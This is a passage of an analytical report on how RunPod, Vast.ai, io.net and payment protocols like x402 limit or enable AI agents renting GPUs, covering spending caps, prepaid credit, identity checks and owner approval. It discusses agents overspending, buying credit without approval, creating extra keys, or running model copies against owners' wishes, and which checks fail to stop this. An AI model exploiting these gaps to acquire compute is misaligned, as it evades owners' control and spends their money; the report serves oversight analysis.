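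## RunPod: prepaid credit and an hourly spending limit

RunPod, a San Francisco company, rents out spare GPUs from data centres. It has more than $120 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Stripe, which processes its card payments. Unlike CoreWeave, RunPod doesn't require customers to go through a sales team. It advertises its service under the title *Rent a cloud GPU. Any model. Under 30 seconds*.

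RunPod lists two account limits for Pods, its ordinary GPU machines. The customer has to pay in advance, and the account has an hourly spending limit. Neither restriction is set as a number of GPUs or vCPUs.

### Paying before the machine starts

A new customer can buy as little as $10 of credit, and RunPod deducts the cost of Pods and storage as the customer uses them. To start a Pod, the customer needs enough credit to run it for an hour. RunPod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists the H100 SXM, a version of the H100 common in large AI servers, at $4.39 an hour, so $10 pays for about two and a quarter hours on one. A Pod with eight of them requires a balance of at least $35.12 to start.

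As worded, the rule compares the balance only with the cost of the new Pod, not with the cost of Pods already running. If RunPod applies it literally, a customer with $10 could start many H100s one after another. They wouldn't get more computing for the money, because eighteen H100s would use up $10 in under eight minutes.

Unlike Lambda, RunPod doesn't give customers credit, because they pay before using the GPUs. It therefore has less reason to find out who they are. Stolen cards are probably its main remaining risk, because the real cardholder can dispute the payment after the thief has used the GPUs.

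RunPod typically bills organisation accounts after use, so they have no credit balance to run out. An agent working inside a company's account may therefore face only the hourly spending limit.

### What $80 an hour buys

By default, an account can spend at most $80 an hour across all its resources. RunPod says this limit protects against misconfigured workloads and runaway processes, which would cover many of the ways an agent could overspend. The limit rises automatically with the account's history, and customers who need a higher one sooner can ask support.

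The automatic increases can be awkward for owners, because an agent that rents GPUs for months without drawing complaints builds up the same history as a careful human customer, and the limit could rise without the owner asking. Some hyperscaler quotas work similarly. Google Cloud tells customers that their quotas might increase as they use more.

Spending $80 an hour comes to $1,920 a day, or $57,600 over 30 days. At a price of p dollars per GPU-hour, the limit allows 80/p GPUs, rounded down. The table uses RunPod's list prices for Pods.

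| GPU | Memory per GPU | Price per GPU-hour | Most GPUs at $80 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | $8.99 | 8 |
| B200 | 180 GB | $7.99 | 10 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $5.29 | 15 |
| H100 SXM | 80 GB | $4.39 | 18 |
| A100 SXM | 80 GB | $2.19 | 36 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | $0.89 | 89 |
| RTX A5000 | 24 GB | $0.27 | 296 |

These figures leave out storage, which counts towards the same limit. Ten B200s cost $79.90 an hour, leaving 10 cents for disks.

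The cheap GPUs at the bottom of the table can add up to a lot of computing power. Together, the 296 A5000s would have about 7,100 GB of memory, three times as much as the eight B300s. The A5000s would be a poor choice for training a large model, but they could run several hundred copies of a small one. RunPod may not have 296 of them free at once.

RunPod's cheaper tier, Community Cloud, offers the H100 SXM from $2.69 an hour, and at that price the hourly spending limit would allow 29 of them.

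RunPod's cluster price is more relevant for training a large model. The company advertises clusters of up to 64 GPUs with no commitment. At $4.79 an hour per H100, a full cluster would cost about $307 an hour, nearly four times the default limit. An agent with a new account could rent at most 16 of those GPUs. To rent more, it would have to wait for an increase or ask a person for one.

### Automatic top-ups

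At the default limit of $80 an hour, a $500 balance lasts 6.25 hours. It would also run one H100 for nearly five days. A customer who doesn't add credit can spend only $500 in either case, so the balance is a much tighter limit than the hourly one.

With auto-pay, the customer saves a card and chooses a threshold and a top-up amount, and RunPod charges the card that amount whenever the balance drops near the threshold. RunPod tries to charge the card at most once an hour, so sustained spending can't exceed the top-up amount per hour or $80 per hour, whichever is smaller.

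With a $25 top-up, for example, an agent could keep five H100s running indefinitely, at a cost of $21.95 an hour. It could also spend any credit already in the account, so an agent that started with $500 could spend about $1,100 on the first day, but only $600 a day after that. With a $200 top-up, the $80 hourly limit would cap spending instead, and RunPod would charge the card every two and a half hours on average.

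This arithmetic assumes nobody adds credit by hand. The once-an-hour rule applies only to auto-pay, so an agent that could log in to the website and use the saved card might buy more credit or raise the top-up amount.

An agent doesn't need much access to rent GPUs. RunPod runs a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI tools to other services, and explains how to connect Claude, ChatGPT and several coding agents to it. Once the owner either signs in and approves the connection or supplies an API key, the agent can create and manage Pods.

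RunPod doesn't list payments among this server's functions, so an owner could limit a connected agent to spending about $50 by putting $50 in the account and leaving auto-pay off. The agent could still spend it on an H100, even if the owner meant it for generating images on a cheap GPU.

### Prepaid cards and cryptocurrency

RunPod accepts prepaid cards, which Lambda and DigitalOcean refuse. RunPod's *Billing overview* recommends depositing at least $100 at a time when using one. According to RunPod's guide to funding an account, Stripe sets its own minimums for prepaid cards to prevent fraud, so a small deposit can fail even after a large one has gone through.

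An owner who gave an agent a prepaid card with $50 for buying datasets is therefore more exposed on RunPod. Stripe might decline the payment, but if it doesn't, the agent can rent an H100 for about 11 hours.

With an ordinary credit card, the agent could spend more, but the owner might notice sooner than at Lambda, because RunPod charges the card before the agent uses the GPUs and each top-up appears as a separate payment. RunPod warns that the bank may also ask the cardholder to confirm a payment, which would involve the owner much as 3-D Secure does.

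The payment processor may also refuse all payments from an account, usually for about 24 hours, if it detects several failed attempts in a short period. This is meant to stop fraudsters who try a list of stolen card numbers. It would probably also stop an agent that tried every card it could find, but not an agent with one working card.

Customers can also pay in cryptocurrency through outside payment processors, but must complete any identity check the processor requires before their first payment. RunPod's funding guide recommends opening an account with one of them, crypto.com, and completing its checks in advance, as a backup in case a card fails.

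Paying RunPod with cryptocurrency may involve a stricter identity check than paying by card. An agent that had only a wallet could get stuck when the payment processor asked for a document, though an agent that could use its owner's verified account might avoid this problem.

For payments above $5,000, RunPod offers invoices that businesses can pay by bank transfer or card. Customers have to arrange these with the sales team, so an agent would again have to deal with a person.

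### What happens when the balance reaches zero

RunPod bills every five minutes and stops all of an account's Pods when the balance reaches $0. It keeps any data stored on a network volume, a disk that exists separately from the Pod. If a Pod has no network volume, RunPod deletes the Pod, and the customer can't recover the data.

RunPod continues to charge for a network volume while the Pods are stopped, and may eventually delete even that volume if the balance stays at zero.

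If auto-pay is off, the automatic stop helps an owner who has lost track of an agent, because forgotten machines stop when the prepaid credit runs out. Even if the five-minute billing cycle delayed the stop slightly, five minutes at the default hourly limit would cost less than $7.

RunPod doesn't refund credit or let customers withdraw it, so an owner can't stop an agent early by taking the money back. Cancelling the card would prevent further deposits, but an agent with a working key could still spend the remaining credit. The owner would have to revoke the key and stop the Pods.

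Losing the data might end an unapproved job for good, unless the agent had copied its work elsewhere. But it could also destroy the logs that would show the owner what the agent had been doing. And if an approved training run used up the balance overnight, the owner could lose days of work.

RunPod suggests two ways to avoid this. Customers can get an email when their balance falls below a threshold they set, but RunPod sends these emails daily, which may be too slow for an account that can spend $500 in an afternoon. They can also turn on auto-pay, which removes the hard stop. Customers with the most valuable work on their Pods therefore have the strongest reason to give up the protection of prepaid credit.

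### Compared with a new hyperscaler account

A new AWS account may be unable to launch any GPU machines. In the forum thread *Unable to create an Windows-server 2022 instance with instance type G4dn.xlarge*, a customer tried to launch a small one and got an error reporting a vCPU limit of 0. The reply said this was the default for the G family, AWS's smaller GPU machines, and that the customer should request an increase. The thread is old, so the default may have changed, but AWS also lists a default of zero for discounted machines in one family of AI chips.

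RunPod's limits let an agent with $10 and a working card rent a GPU, while an AWS quota of zero prevents it from renting even one, however much money it has. An owner who wants an agent to have no GPUs would prefer the zero quota, though it works only inside AWS.

RunPod is better than AWS at stopping a runaway bill, at least when auto-pay is off. An agent with an AWS quota for one machine with eight H100s could spend $28,800 in 30 days at $5 per GPU-hour. At RunPod, an agent with $500 of credit would have to stop at $500.

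With generous auto-pay, the default limit would let the RunPod account spend $57,600 in the same 30 days, twice what the AWS machine would cost. The prepaid balance caps the loss, while the hourly limit mostly helps by giving the owner time to notice.

The hyperscalers have started to add spending limits too. AWS is releasing one to a limited number of customers. The owner of a project, a separate part of the customer's account, sets the project's maximum monthly cost. If the project reaches that amount, AWS pauses it and stops its resources but keeps the data for at least 90 days.

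For an owner worried about a large bill, this is a better control than RunPod's hourly limit, because a $500 monthly limit holds however fast the agent spends. Only project owners can change it, so an agent with lesser permissions couldn't raise it. However, someone has to set it up in advance, whereas RunPod applies its limit to every account by default.

Google's spending limit is much less useful for GPU rentals. Google Cloud (2026) introduced spend caps as a preview on 27 July, and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists only four eligible services, including the one that sells access to its Gemini models. Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, isn't among them. Machines that are already running continue to cost money after a cap takes effect, so an owner who relied on one to stop a rented GPU could keep being charged.

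### Prepayment in place of a quota

RunPod accepts prepayment where other providers would require a quota request. Genesis Cloud, a GPU cloud that requires cards with 3-D Secure, has let customers choose between prepaying and submitting a quota request.

Genesis Cloud bills for use on demand by default. The company says customers without a long-term subscription have to verify a phone number, add a card and request a GPU quota. Panchal's *How to Use Account Balance Feature* explains that, as of July 2025, they could skip the request by switching to prepaid billing. They activated the feature on the website, added a card and paid in at least $10. Genesis Cloud then granted a quota instantly, and they could use its services as long as their balance stayed positive.

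This exchange makes sense if the quota request was mostly a credit check, because prepayment removes the risk that a customer will disappear without paying the bill. Prepayment wouldn't have been much of a substitute if Genesis Cloud had used the request mainly to ration scarce GPUs, since a prepaid customer still occupies a machine. It also wouldn't do much to replace a quota meant to keep GPUs away from dangerous users.

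For an agent, the switch removes a step where staff might have asked what the GPUs were for. A card is still required, so the bank might still ask the owner to confirm. Genesis Cloud also offered automatic top-ups, for example to $100 whenever the balance fell below $20. Panchal doesn't mention a limit on how often these could happen, so RunPod's once-an-hour rule may be safer.

RunPod's Serverless product starts and stops copies of a customer's program, called workers, as requests arrive. RunPod sets the maximum number of workers based on the account's prepaid balance. According to its support site, customers need a balance of $100 to raise the maximum to 10 workers and $300 to raise it to 30. They can raise it to 60 on the website but have to contact support to go higher.

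The GPU determines whether a customer reaches the spending limit or the worker quota first. If each worker uses one H100, at $5.89 an hour, the default spending limit allows 13 workers, so a customer with a quota of 30 couldn't use it all. Thirty workers on the cheapest GPUs would cost only $17.40 an hour, so the customer would reach the quota first.

Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for its customers, increases its quota even more sharply. Adding a payment method raises a customer's limit from no training GPUs to 96, with 32 each of the H200, B200 and B300. The customer still needs enough prepaid credit for the job, and at $5 per GPU-hour, 96 GPUs would cost $480 an hour.

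Paying in advance doesn't always cap the bill, however. The options in DigitalOcean's *How to View Resource Limits for Teams* suggest that some customers can also raise their resource limits there by prepaying. But only certain products stop when the prepaid money runs out. Ordinary virtual machines keep running and adding to the bill, according to DigitalOcean's *How to Manage Serverless Inference Prepayment*. A customer who prepaid there expecting RunPod's hard stop could end up with a higher limit and a debt.

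## Vast.ai: a marketplace of independent hosts

Vast.ai, founded in 2018, is a compute marketplace whose hosts range from people with one gaming PC to large data centres. Like RunPod, Vast.ai takes payment in advance and limits how fast a new account can spend, though it doesn't publish the limit.

### How a rental works

A host installs Vast.ai's software on a machine and chooses a price. One machine can appear as several offers, each for a different share of its GPUs. A renter filters the offers by GPU, price, location and reliability, then accepts one. Vast.ai then starts an instance on the host's machine, gives the renter access and handles the payment. The instance is nearly always a container, an isolated environment that shares the machine's operating system.

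The renter pays for GPU time by the second, for storage as long as the instance exists, and for every byte sent or received. Each host sets these prices separately, so an offer with a cheap GPU can still be expensive for a job that moves a lot of data.

*Vast.ai GPU Cloud Computing Resources (2025)* advertises prices from $0.07 an hour. At that price, the minimum deposit of $5 would pay for about 71 hours, though presumably on an old or small GPU.

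### How a renter can lose a machine

On-demand rentals have a fixed price and take priority over cheaper ones, but each offer has a maximum duration. When that time runs out, the host may extend the rental or stop the instance. According to Vast.ai's guide to *instance types*, the renter can't restart an expired instance, and Vast.ai may delete it after 48 hours. Renters can prepay for an on-demand machine to get a discount of up to 50 per cent.

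Interruptible rentals work by bidding. If one renter bids $0.20 an hour for a GPU and another bids $0.25, the second gets it. If a third renter then takes the same GPU on demand, the second loses it. Vast.ai's *rental types* puts the saving at 50 to 80 per cent, but losing a bid stops the running programs. The data stays on the machine, and the instance resumes if its bid wins again, possibly after a long wait.

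Hosts can also go offline, for example when a home machine loses power or its internet connection. Vast.ai therefore gives each machine a reliability score, which starts at 60 per cent and rises as the machine stays available. An agent that saves its work elsewhere and can rent a replacement would cope with these problems fairly well, though they would be more annoying for a person who has to notice the failure first.

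### What Vast.ai asks of renters

A new renter creates an account, verifies an email address and buys credit. Vast.ai's sign-up guide for renters doesn't include a step for submitting an identity document. The company accepts credit cards through Stripe and cryptocurrency through the payment companies BitPay and Crypto.com, which may run their own identity checks.

Vast.ai's documentation gives no cap on the number of machines or GPUs, but under *account settings* it describes a limit on the rate of spending. The limit is "near zero" until the customer verifies their email address, then rises automatically over time. Business customers can write in for a larger increase, and customers who pay in cryptocurrency are also eligible for increases.

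Without a figure for the limit, we cannot work out how many GPUs a new account could run on its first day. As at RunPod, the number would depend on the GPUs' prices, and the limit could rise without the account owner asking.

Verifying an email address is a very weak check against an agent. It proves only that someone could read the inbox at sign-up, which the agent may be able to do. Vast.ai doesn't repeat the check when a customer changes the address.

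Customers might open several accounts to try to multiply the limit. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Vast.ai may examine personal information to find people who use more than one account, and may check payments for fraud. The policy doesn't specify how often Vast.ai runs these checks or what happens to the accounts.

The prepaid balance is a firmer limit, but it doesn't stop storage charges. When the balance reaches zero, Vast.ai stops the instances without deleting them, and its billing page of January 2025 warned that it would periodically charge a saved card for the resulting debt until the customer deleted them. A customer who deposited $50 and forgot about the account could therefore pay somewhat more than $50, though much less than if the GPUs had kept running. Customers can also turn on automatic top-ups, which weaken the limit as they do at RunPod.

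An owner who discovers an unapproved account may be able to get some money back from Vast.ai, unlike from RunPod. As of January 2025, Vast.ai usually refunded unspent credit bought by card, but not credit bought with cryptocurrency.

### The identity checks fall on hosts

Hosts must verify their identity and accept a hosting agreement, according to Vast.ai's *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. The company vets data centres more closely in its Secure Cloud, a group of offers for customers with stricter security needs. *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* explains that Vast.ai collects documents on each of these data centres' ownership, identity and source of funds. Banks run similar checks on business customers.

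Checking hosts more carefully than prepaid renters makes commercial sense, because a dishonest host could steal data from many customers. But checking hosts does little to identify who is renting the GPUs.

The "verified" label on an offer applies to the machine. To qualify, a machine must pass the test described in *how to self test*, which simulates real workloads, and meet the hardware and network requirements in *verification stages*. *Understanding Verification* describes a fully automated process whose assessments also shift with supply and demand, so a machine could lose the label or fail to get it through no fault of its owner.

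Vast.ai generally shows renters where a machine is but not who runs it, even with the Secure Cloud filter on, according to *Vast.ai* by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, part of SemiAnalysis's 2025 review of GPU clouds. Their first test machine, in Czechia, worked, but they had to guess the provider from its IP address.

Hosts control the hardware and run the operating system beneath the containers. Containers separate renters from one another but give them much less protection from the host. Vast.ai argues that hosts have little incentive to snoop, since they would risk a reputation that took time to build and would have to work out which data was valuable. This argument is reasonable for training data but weaker for passwords and access keys, which are easy to recognise and use.

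Vast.ai advises customers not to store credentials in instances, but *vastai*, a third-party site's copy of Vast.ai's instructions for AI agents, explains how to save access tokens for services such as OpenAI so that they load into each new instance. An agent following these instructions on behalf of a willing owner could put the owner's OpenAI key on a stranger's computer.

An agent running copies of a model against its owner's wishes would face the same risk, because the host could read the model's files or unplug the machine. But hosts probably wouldn't look, since they earn money for as long as the rental lasts.

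### Renting through software

Vast.ai lets software do nearly everything a renter can do on the website. *Vast.ai Documentation* lists functions for searching offers, accepting an offer, changing a bid and deleting an instance. Software can also transfer credit to another user's account, which the renter might not expect.

By default, a Vast.ai API key gives full access to the account, including billing and the creation of more keys. An agent with such a key could create others, so an owner who wants to shut it out needs to check for them after deleting the original. Vast.ai also offers keys with narrower permissions, such as one that can manage instances but not billing.

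Vast.ai enforces a minimum interval between requests of the same kind from the same user, according to *rate limits and errors*. This slows a program down but doesn't cap how much it can rent. If the interval for new rentals were one second, a program could still request forty machines in under a minute.

Vast.ai welcomes agents and publishes a skill, which is a set of instructions that agents can load, and plugins for the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. In *Using Vast.ai with Agents*, the company promises to cover everything "from renting a GPU to a working result, hands-off". The sample requests include finding the cheapest offers with four H100s and renting the first match. Once an instance is running, the agent can read files on it that list the installed programs and how to reach them.

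One plugin command reports the balance, the current hourly spending and the projected spending over 24 hours. This would help a careful agent stay within a budget, but the command doesn't enforce one. If the account runs out of credit, the skill directs the agent to the billing page on the website. An agent with only an API key would probably have to ask the owner to add credit, while one that controlled a browser with a saved card might be able to add it itself.

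In the skill, Vast.ai also tells agents to always skip the confirmation prompt when deleting an instance, because the prompt would leave them stuck. Deletion is permanent, so an agent that picks the wrong instance could destroy days of its owner's work.

### What fits on one machine

In January 2025 Vast.ai had more than 10,000 listings. One machine can have several listings, so this isn't a count of GPUs, and other customers may have rented many of them since then. The 2026 shortage has mostly affected data-centre GPUs under large contracts, so gaming GPUs in people's homes may be easier to find.

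For many jobs, the size of the largest single machine matters more than the number of machines. Vast.ai's requirements for hosts give the example of a machine with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, each with 96 GB of memory, for a total of 768 GB. Running a model usually takes about two bytes of memory per parameter (an adjustable number in the model), so this machine could run a model with somewhat under 384 billion parameters.

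Training takes far more memory, because the GPUs also have to store running totals and gradients, which show how to adjust each parameter. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, which would limit the same machine to fewer than 48 billion parameters.

Adjusting an existing model can be much cheaper. Vast.ai advertises a guide to fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on two RTX 4090s. The method compresses the model and trains only a LoRA adapter, as the Weights & Biases service does. A renter may therefore need only one machine to change a model's behaviour.

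### Forty GPUs, with and without communication

Prices on Vast.ai vary by host, but at RunPod's list price of $0.89 an hour per GPU, renting 40 RTX 4090s would cost $35.60 an hour, and $500 would last about 14 hours. How much work the renter gets done for that money depends on how much the machines have to communicate.

Running many copies of a small model requires hardly any communication between machines. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB, so it fits in the 24 GB of memory on one RTX 4090. Each machine would take just under two minutes to download it over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. The 40 copies could work separately on different documents, images or programs. If a host went offline, the renter would lose one copy's unfinished task.

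Vast.ai's Serverless service, like RunPod's, automates this kind of job. Customers set a maximum number of machines, which is useful to an owner as long as the agent can't change it.

Suppose the renter wants to train the same model. Full training needs about 112 GB of memory, so the renter would need the 40 GPUs in larger machines, say five with eight GPUs each. In the usual method, each machine processes its own share of the data, and all five then average their gradients before the next step. Each machine has to send and receive at least 14 GB per step, which takes about 112 seconds at one gigabit per second.

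If each step takes 10 seconds to compute, the GPUs spend more than 90 per cent of their time waiting. The table shows the effect on a training run of 10,000 steps.

| | Calculation only | With the exchange over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 10 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Total time | 28 hours | 14 days |
| GPU cost at $35.60 an hour | About $990 | About $12,060 |

Data transfer would add at least $1,400 to the renter's bill, even at $1 per terabyte, because each of the five machines would send and receive at least 280 terabytes in total. In a data centre built for training, the connections are fast enough that exchanging data takes only a small part of each step's time.

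Some training methods reduce communication by having each machine train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its changes. If the five machines exchanged data every 500 steps, they would calculate for 5,000 seconds and then communicate for about 112, or roughly 2% of the total time. Slow links alone therefore don't rule out training on scattered machines. But the full training state still has to fit on each machine in this simple version, and the renter has to handle hosts that drop out or run at different speeds.

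Nanos and colleagues also found that the containers prevented them from using the standard tools for running one job across many machines. Vast.ai has a few virtual machines as well, which give the renter a complete operating system. It offers connected clusters on request, which would solve the communication problem.

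## io.net: GPU rental offered to software agents

io.net is a compute marketplace that settles payments on Solana, a blockchain. On 25 March 2026 it launched a service for AI agents to rent its GPUs, which it has called both Agent Cloud and Agent Compute. RunPod and Vast.ai also let agents start machines, but io.net gives the agent a way to pay as well.

io.net's press release, carried in The Green Sheet's *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), puts the supply at over 10,000 GPUs in more than 130 countries. BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* puts it at roughly 30,000. Neither figure shows how many are free at a given moment.

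### How an agent rents a machine

Agent Cloud is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard RunPod also uses. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The agent's software shows this list to the AI model. When the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the software sends the request to the server, which carries it out and returns a result the model can read. The owner can ask for the cheapest cluster with four H100s in plain English, and the model chooses which tools to use.

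In September 2026, io.net's *Agent Cloud* listed 18 tools, 11 for containers and 7 for virtual machines. io.net has since added tools for checking the account's credit and buying more. A typical rental has six steps:

1. Check the credit. The agent looks up the account's prepaid balance and how long it will last at the current rate of spending.
2. Choose the hardware. A catalogue lists the GPU types and, for some of them, the country.
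3. Get a price. io.net estimates the cost of a particular configuration in a particular place.
4. Deploy. io.net charges for the first hour immediately, then deducts usage every few minutes.
5. Watch the balance. The agent repeats the credit check while the machine runs.
6. Destroy the machine. Otherwise it runs until the credit is gone, at which point io.net terminates it.

Suppose the account holds $400 and the agent starts a machine that costs $16 an hour. At io.net's advertised prices, $16 an hour would pay for four to seven H100s. io.net takes $16 for the first hour, which leaves $384, enough for 24 hours at that rate. The credit check includes a warning once the credit covers less than 24 hours. If the agent started a second identical machine, io.net would take another $16 and the hourly rate would double, so the remaining $368 would last 11.5 hours.

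The warning depends on time, so it is little help to an owner who worries about the total bill. If the account had started with $5,000, the agent would have spent $4,616 before the warning appeared. The warning also appears only in the credit check, so an agent that never runs the check can't pass it on to the owner.

io.net doesn't refund the first hour. An agent that made ten failed attempts of three minutes each on the $16 machine would pay $160 for half an hour of use.

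The agent can also pay for a fixed number of hours in advance. io.net's documents conflict on whether ending that rental early brings a refund. *IO Credits* says the unused money returns to the account as credit, but *iocloud*, the guide to io.net's command-line software, warns that deleting early refunds nothing. It is safer to assume that the money is lost. Unspent credit is easier to recover than at RunPod, because customers can ask io.net to refund purchased credit. Its finance team reviews each request, typically within three to seven business days.

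io.net's press release promises that developers can set spending limits and resource caps. Its instructions for Agent Cloud don't explain how, and they don't mention an hourly limit like RunPod's $80. The main limit on an agent is therefore the credit balance, and the agent may be able to refill that.

Containers in different io.net deployments have no network connection to each other, according to *iocloud*, so an agent couldn't easily combine them to train a large model.

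### How x402 works

Web servers answer each request with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. Code 402, "Payment Required", had no standard use for decades. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase built a payment protocol called x402 around this code and released it in May 2025, according to API Evangelist's *x402*. Coinbase has since handed the protocol over to a foundation that the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July. Its 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Google and AWS.

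Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* describes the exchange. The agent's software requests something from a server, which replies with code 402 and a bill listing the amount, the accepted currencies and the payment address. The software pays from its wallet and repeats the request with proof of payment. The server checks the payment and delivers what the software requested, with a receipt. Many sellers leave the checking to a facilitator, a company that verifies and settles payments so the seller doesn't need its own connection to a blockchain.

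io.net uses x402 when an agent's credit is too low. Say the agent wants the $16 machine but has only $4. io.net returns a bill for the missing $12 plus the payment provider's fee, in the stablecoin USDC. The agent transfers the money on Solana and tries again, and the machine starts.

The payment has to match the bill to the cent, because io.net identifies payments by their amount. An agent that rounded a bill for 16.04 USDC up to 17 would get neither credit nor a machine and would have to write to io.net support for a refund.

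An agent can also buy credit in advance, from $1 to $10,000 at a time. A $10,000 purchase would pay for the $16-an-hour machine for 625 hours, or about 26 days. If the agent paid by card, the bank might ask the owner to confirm a payment that large. A wallet transfer normally requires only the wallet's key, so an agent that holds the key can pay without anyone contacting the owner, unless the owner has set limits on the wallet.

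Most x402 payments are far smaller. Genfinity (2026) reported in April that the protocol had carried over 75 million payments worth $24.24 million in 30 days. That averages 32 cents, enough for about four minutes on one GPU at $5 an hour. The count may be unreliable, since Genfinity also gives a weekly figure of 156,000 transactions, or under a million a month. Either way, people and agents seem to use x402 mostly for things much cheaper than a day on a GPU server.

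### Does the agent need a login or the owner's approval?

BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, wrote that agents can now rent GPUs from io.net "without a single ticket, KYC form, or login". At launch, io.net encouraged this reading by presenting logins and identity checks as barriers that Agent Cloud would remove.

BlockEden.xyz's claim about the login is wrong, or at least misleading. To connect an agent, the customer has to supply a personal key from the io.net dashboard, which requires an account. Without a valid key, the agent gets an authentication error. The claim is right only in that the agent doesn't have to log in again for each rental.

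The claim about identity checks is better supported. New customers can register through an existing account with Google, GitHub or several other services, or by entering a code that io.net emails them. Neither method involves uploading an identity document. As at Vast.ai, the email code proves only that someone can read the inbox. io.net's payment processors may run their own checks, particularly on customers who buy credit through the website, where Stripe handles card payments.

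io.net now says that the agent doesn't buy credit or send a payment without the owner's approval. When the credit runs low, the agent should tell the owner and ask whether to top up and by how much.

As far as the published procedure shows, io.net asks the agent to get the owner's approval before buying credit but doesn't enforce this. The tool for buying credit requires only an amount, not evidence that the owner agreed. io.net then credits any transfer that matches its quote, so it can't distinguish a payment the owner approved from one the agent made on its own.

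The instruction is still useful. In September, *Agent Cloud* didn't mention approval and described the agent paying the bill "without a human opening the dashboard". AI models usually follow the instructions that come with a tool, so the new wording probably leads most agents to ask first. But it wouldn't stop an agent that ignored the instruction or wrongly concluded that the owner had already agreed.

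An owner who wants a firm rule can keep the wallet's key and make each payment personally. The agent can then request money but not spend more than the existing credit. Cloudflare's software for building agents also has a setting, off by default, that prompts a person to confirm x402 payments.

As at RunPod, an owner who wants to shut an agent out has to stop its machines as well as revoke its key.

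### Buying without an account

An agent can use x402 to pay io.net without using the billing page, but it still needs an account, whereas some other sellers require only payment.

Many of these services sell a single task. *How to Build an Autonomous Agent That Pays for Its Own GPU*, a tutorial for the GPU-Bridge service, describes an agent that pays in USDC for each answer from a model, without registering. The agent receives only the answer and can't use the seller's GPU for anything else.

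Tempo runs a blockchain for payments, and its *Pay for compute and code execution* advertises GPU computing with "No cloud accounts" from Modal, a company that runs customers' programs on its servers. Buyers pay through the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Tempo and Stripe wrote together. MPP follows the same steps as x402 but can also take cards through Stripe. Cloudflare's *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)* lists three kinds of charge: one-off payments, metered usage and subscriptions. Metering suits GPU work because buyers often don't know in advance how long a job will take.

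Modal itself requires an account and a key, according to the payments company xpay. Tempo's offer uses Tempo's own web address, so the jobs probably run on an account that Tempo or a partner holds with Modal. If so, Modal knows the intermediary but not the agent, and all of the intermediary's customers would share any quota Modal applies.

Renting a whole machine gives the agent much more freedom, since it can run any program, including its own copy of an openly available model, for as long as it can pay. A few small resellers offer this too. ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for agents, lists *x402 Compute*, which offers GPU machines from Vultr and DigitalOcean to customers who pay from a wallet.

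When a reseller is the customer, DigitalOcean's payment check identifies the reseller, so an agent could end up on a DigitalOcean GPU without DigitalOcean seeing the name or card of the agent's owner. The agent also never applies for a quota, though it can't rent more than the reseller's account allows. If one buyer misused a machine, DigitalOcean might close the reseller's account and cut off all its other buyers, which gives the reseller some reason to watch what its customers do.

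These businesses can be tiny. Compute Lease describes itself as "a one-person infrastructure shop" and is still in public preview. It rents out machines from the German company Hetzner and takes payment through MPP. It bans workloads from sanctioned countries, but it probably can't check this thoroughly because all it has is a wallet payment.

*Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes a similar service, Conway Cloud, which sells ordinary servers and AI model inference for stablecoin without requiring an account or identity check. In February, Christopher wrote that nobody had yet verified whether it worked at meaningful scale.

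An agent with only a wallet can therefore buy model answers easily, and it may be able to rent a GPU machine from a reseller. Renting many machines this way would be difficult because the resellers are small and depend on larger providers during a shortage.

An agent needs a model's output to decide each next step. If it lost access to its usual model, it might be able to continue by buying answers from another one, without renting GPUs. The seller would still control that model and could refuse requests or cut the agent off, so the agent would have more control on a rented machine.

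### Agents that open their own accounts

Since April 2026, agents have been able to open accounts at Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and software. Cloudflare (2026) explains that this works through a service called Stripe Projects. The owner signs in to Stripe and adds a payment method. The agent then picks a service from a catalogue, and Stripe confirms the owner's identity to Cloudflare, which creates the account and gives the agent a key. A person has to accept Cloudflare's terms of service but doesn't have to do anything else.

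So Stripe vouches for the owner. Daytona, another provider in the scheme, tells customers that Stripe "can vouch for you". Stripe's word is a stronger identity check than an email code, but like a passport or card check, it doesn't show that the owner wanted the purchase.

The spending limit helps fill that gap. By default, Stripe lets an agent spend at most $100 a month with any one provider, and the agent never sees the card number. At $5 per GPU-hour, $100 would pay for 20 hours on one GPU. But an agent that used ten providers could spend $1,000 a month.

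An agent can also buy a higher quota through Stripe Projects. Blaxel, which provides isolated environments for running code, bases its limits on recent credit purchases, much as RunPod bases its Serverless limits on the prepaid balance.

The providers Stripe lists on its website are mostly hosting, database and software companies, and they include none of the GPU clouds covered so far. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that also rents out GPUs to run them, has endorsed the service. If Hugging Face's GPU products are in the catalogue, or are added later, an agent could start using them with just its owner's Stripe login.

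Edge, a small cloud company, lets an agent sign up before anyone has vouched for it. According to Edge's *Agent Self-Signup*, the agent proves that it holds a cryptographic key and solves a puzzle that takes about a second of computing, which makes mass sign-ups more expensive. The agent then gets a working account with a $0 budget and can publish a simple website, but it can't rent a virtual machine until a person claims the account. Edge deletes unclaimed accounts after about seven days.

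The person claims an account by following a link in an email and signing in with the same address. An agent with its own inbox might be able to do this too, so a claimed account is weak evidence that a person was involved. The payment step is a better safeguard, because Edge can't charge anything until someone adds a card or a prepaid balance.

General Compute comes closer to a GPU cloud. Agents can sign up, create keys and start using models without human help, according to Claw Times, and customers can also run their own models there. But it uses specialised AI chips instead of GPUs and sells model output, so an agent doesn't get a machine it can use freely.

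None of the GPU clouds or marketplaces covered so far offers a way for an agent to open an account without a person behind it. An agent that can use a web browser might complete the ordinary sign-up form at some of them, but it would face the same card and spending checks as any other new customer.

### A bottleneck or a guardrail?

io.net's chief executive, Gaurav Sharma, argues that cloud companies have built their services for businesses with large budgets. In the press release, he says that start-ups and solo developers must either pay the hyperscalers' high prices or spend weeks on procurement. With Agent Cloud, an agent can find the cheapest suitable GPU and manage it while the developer works on the product.

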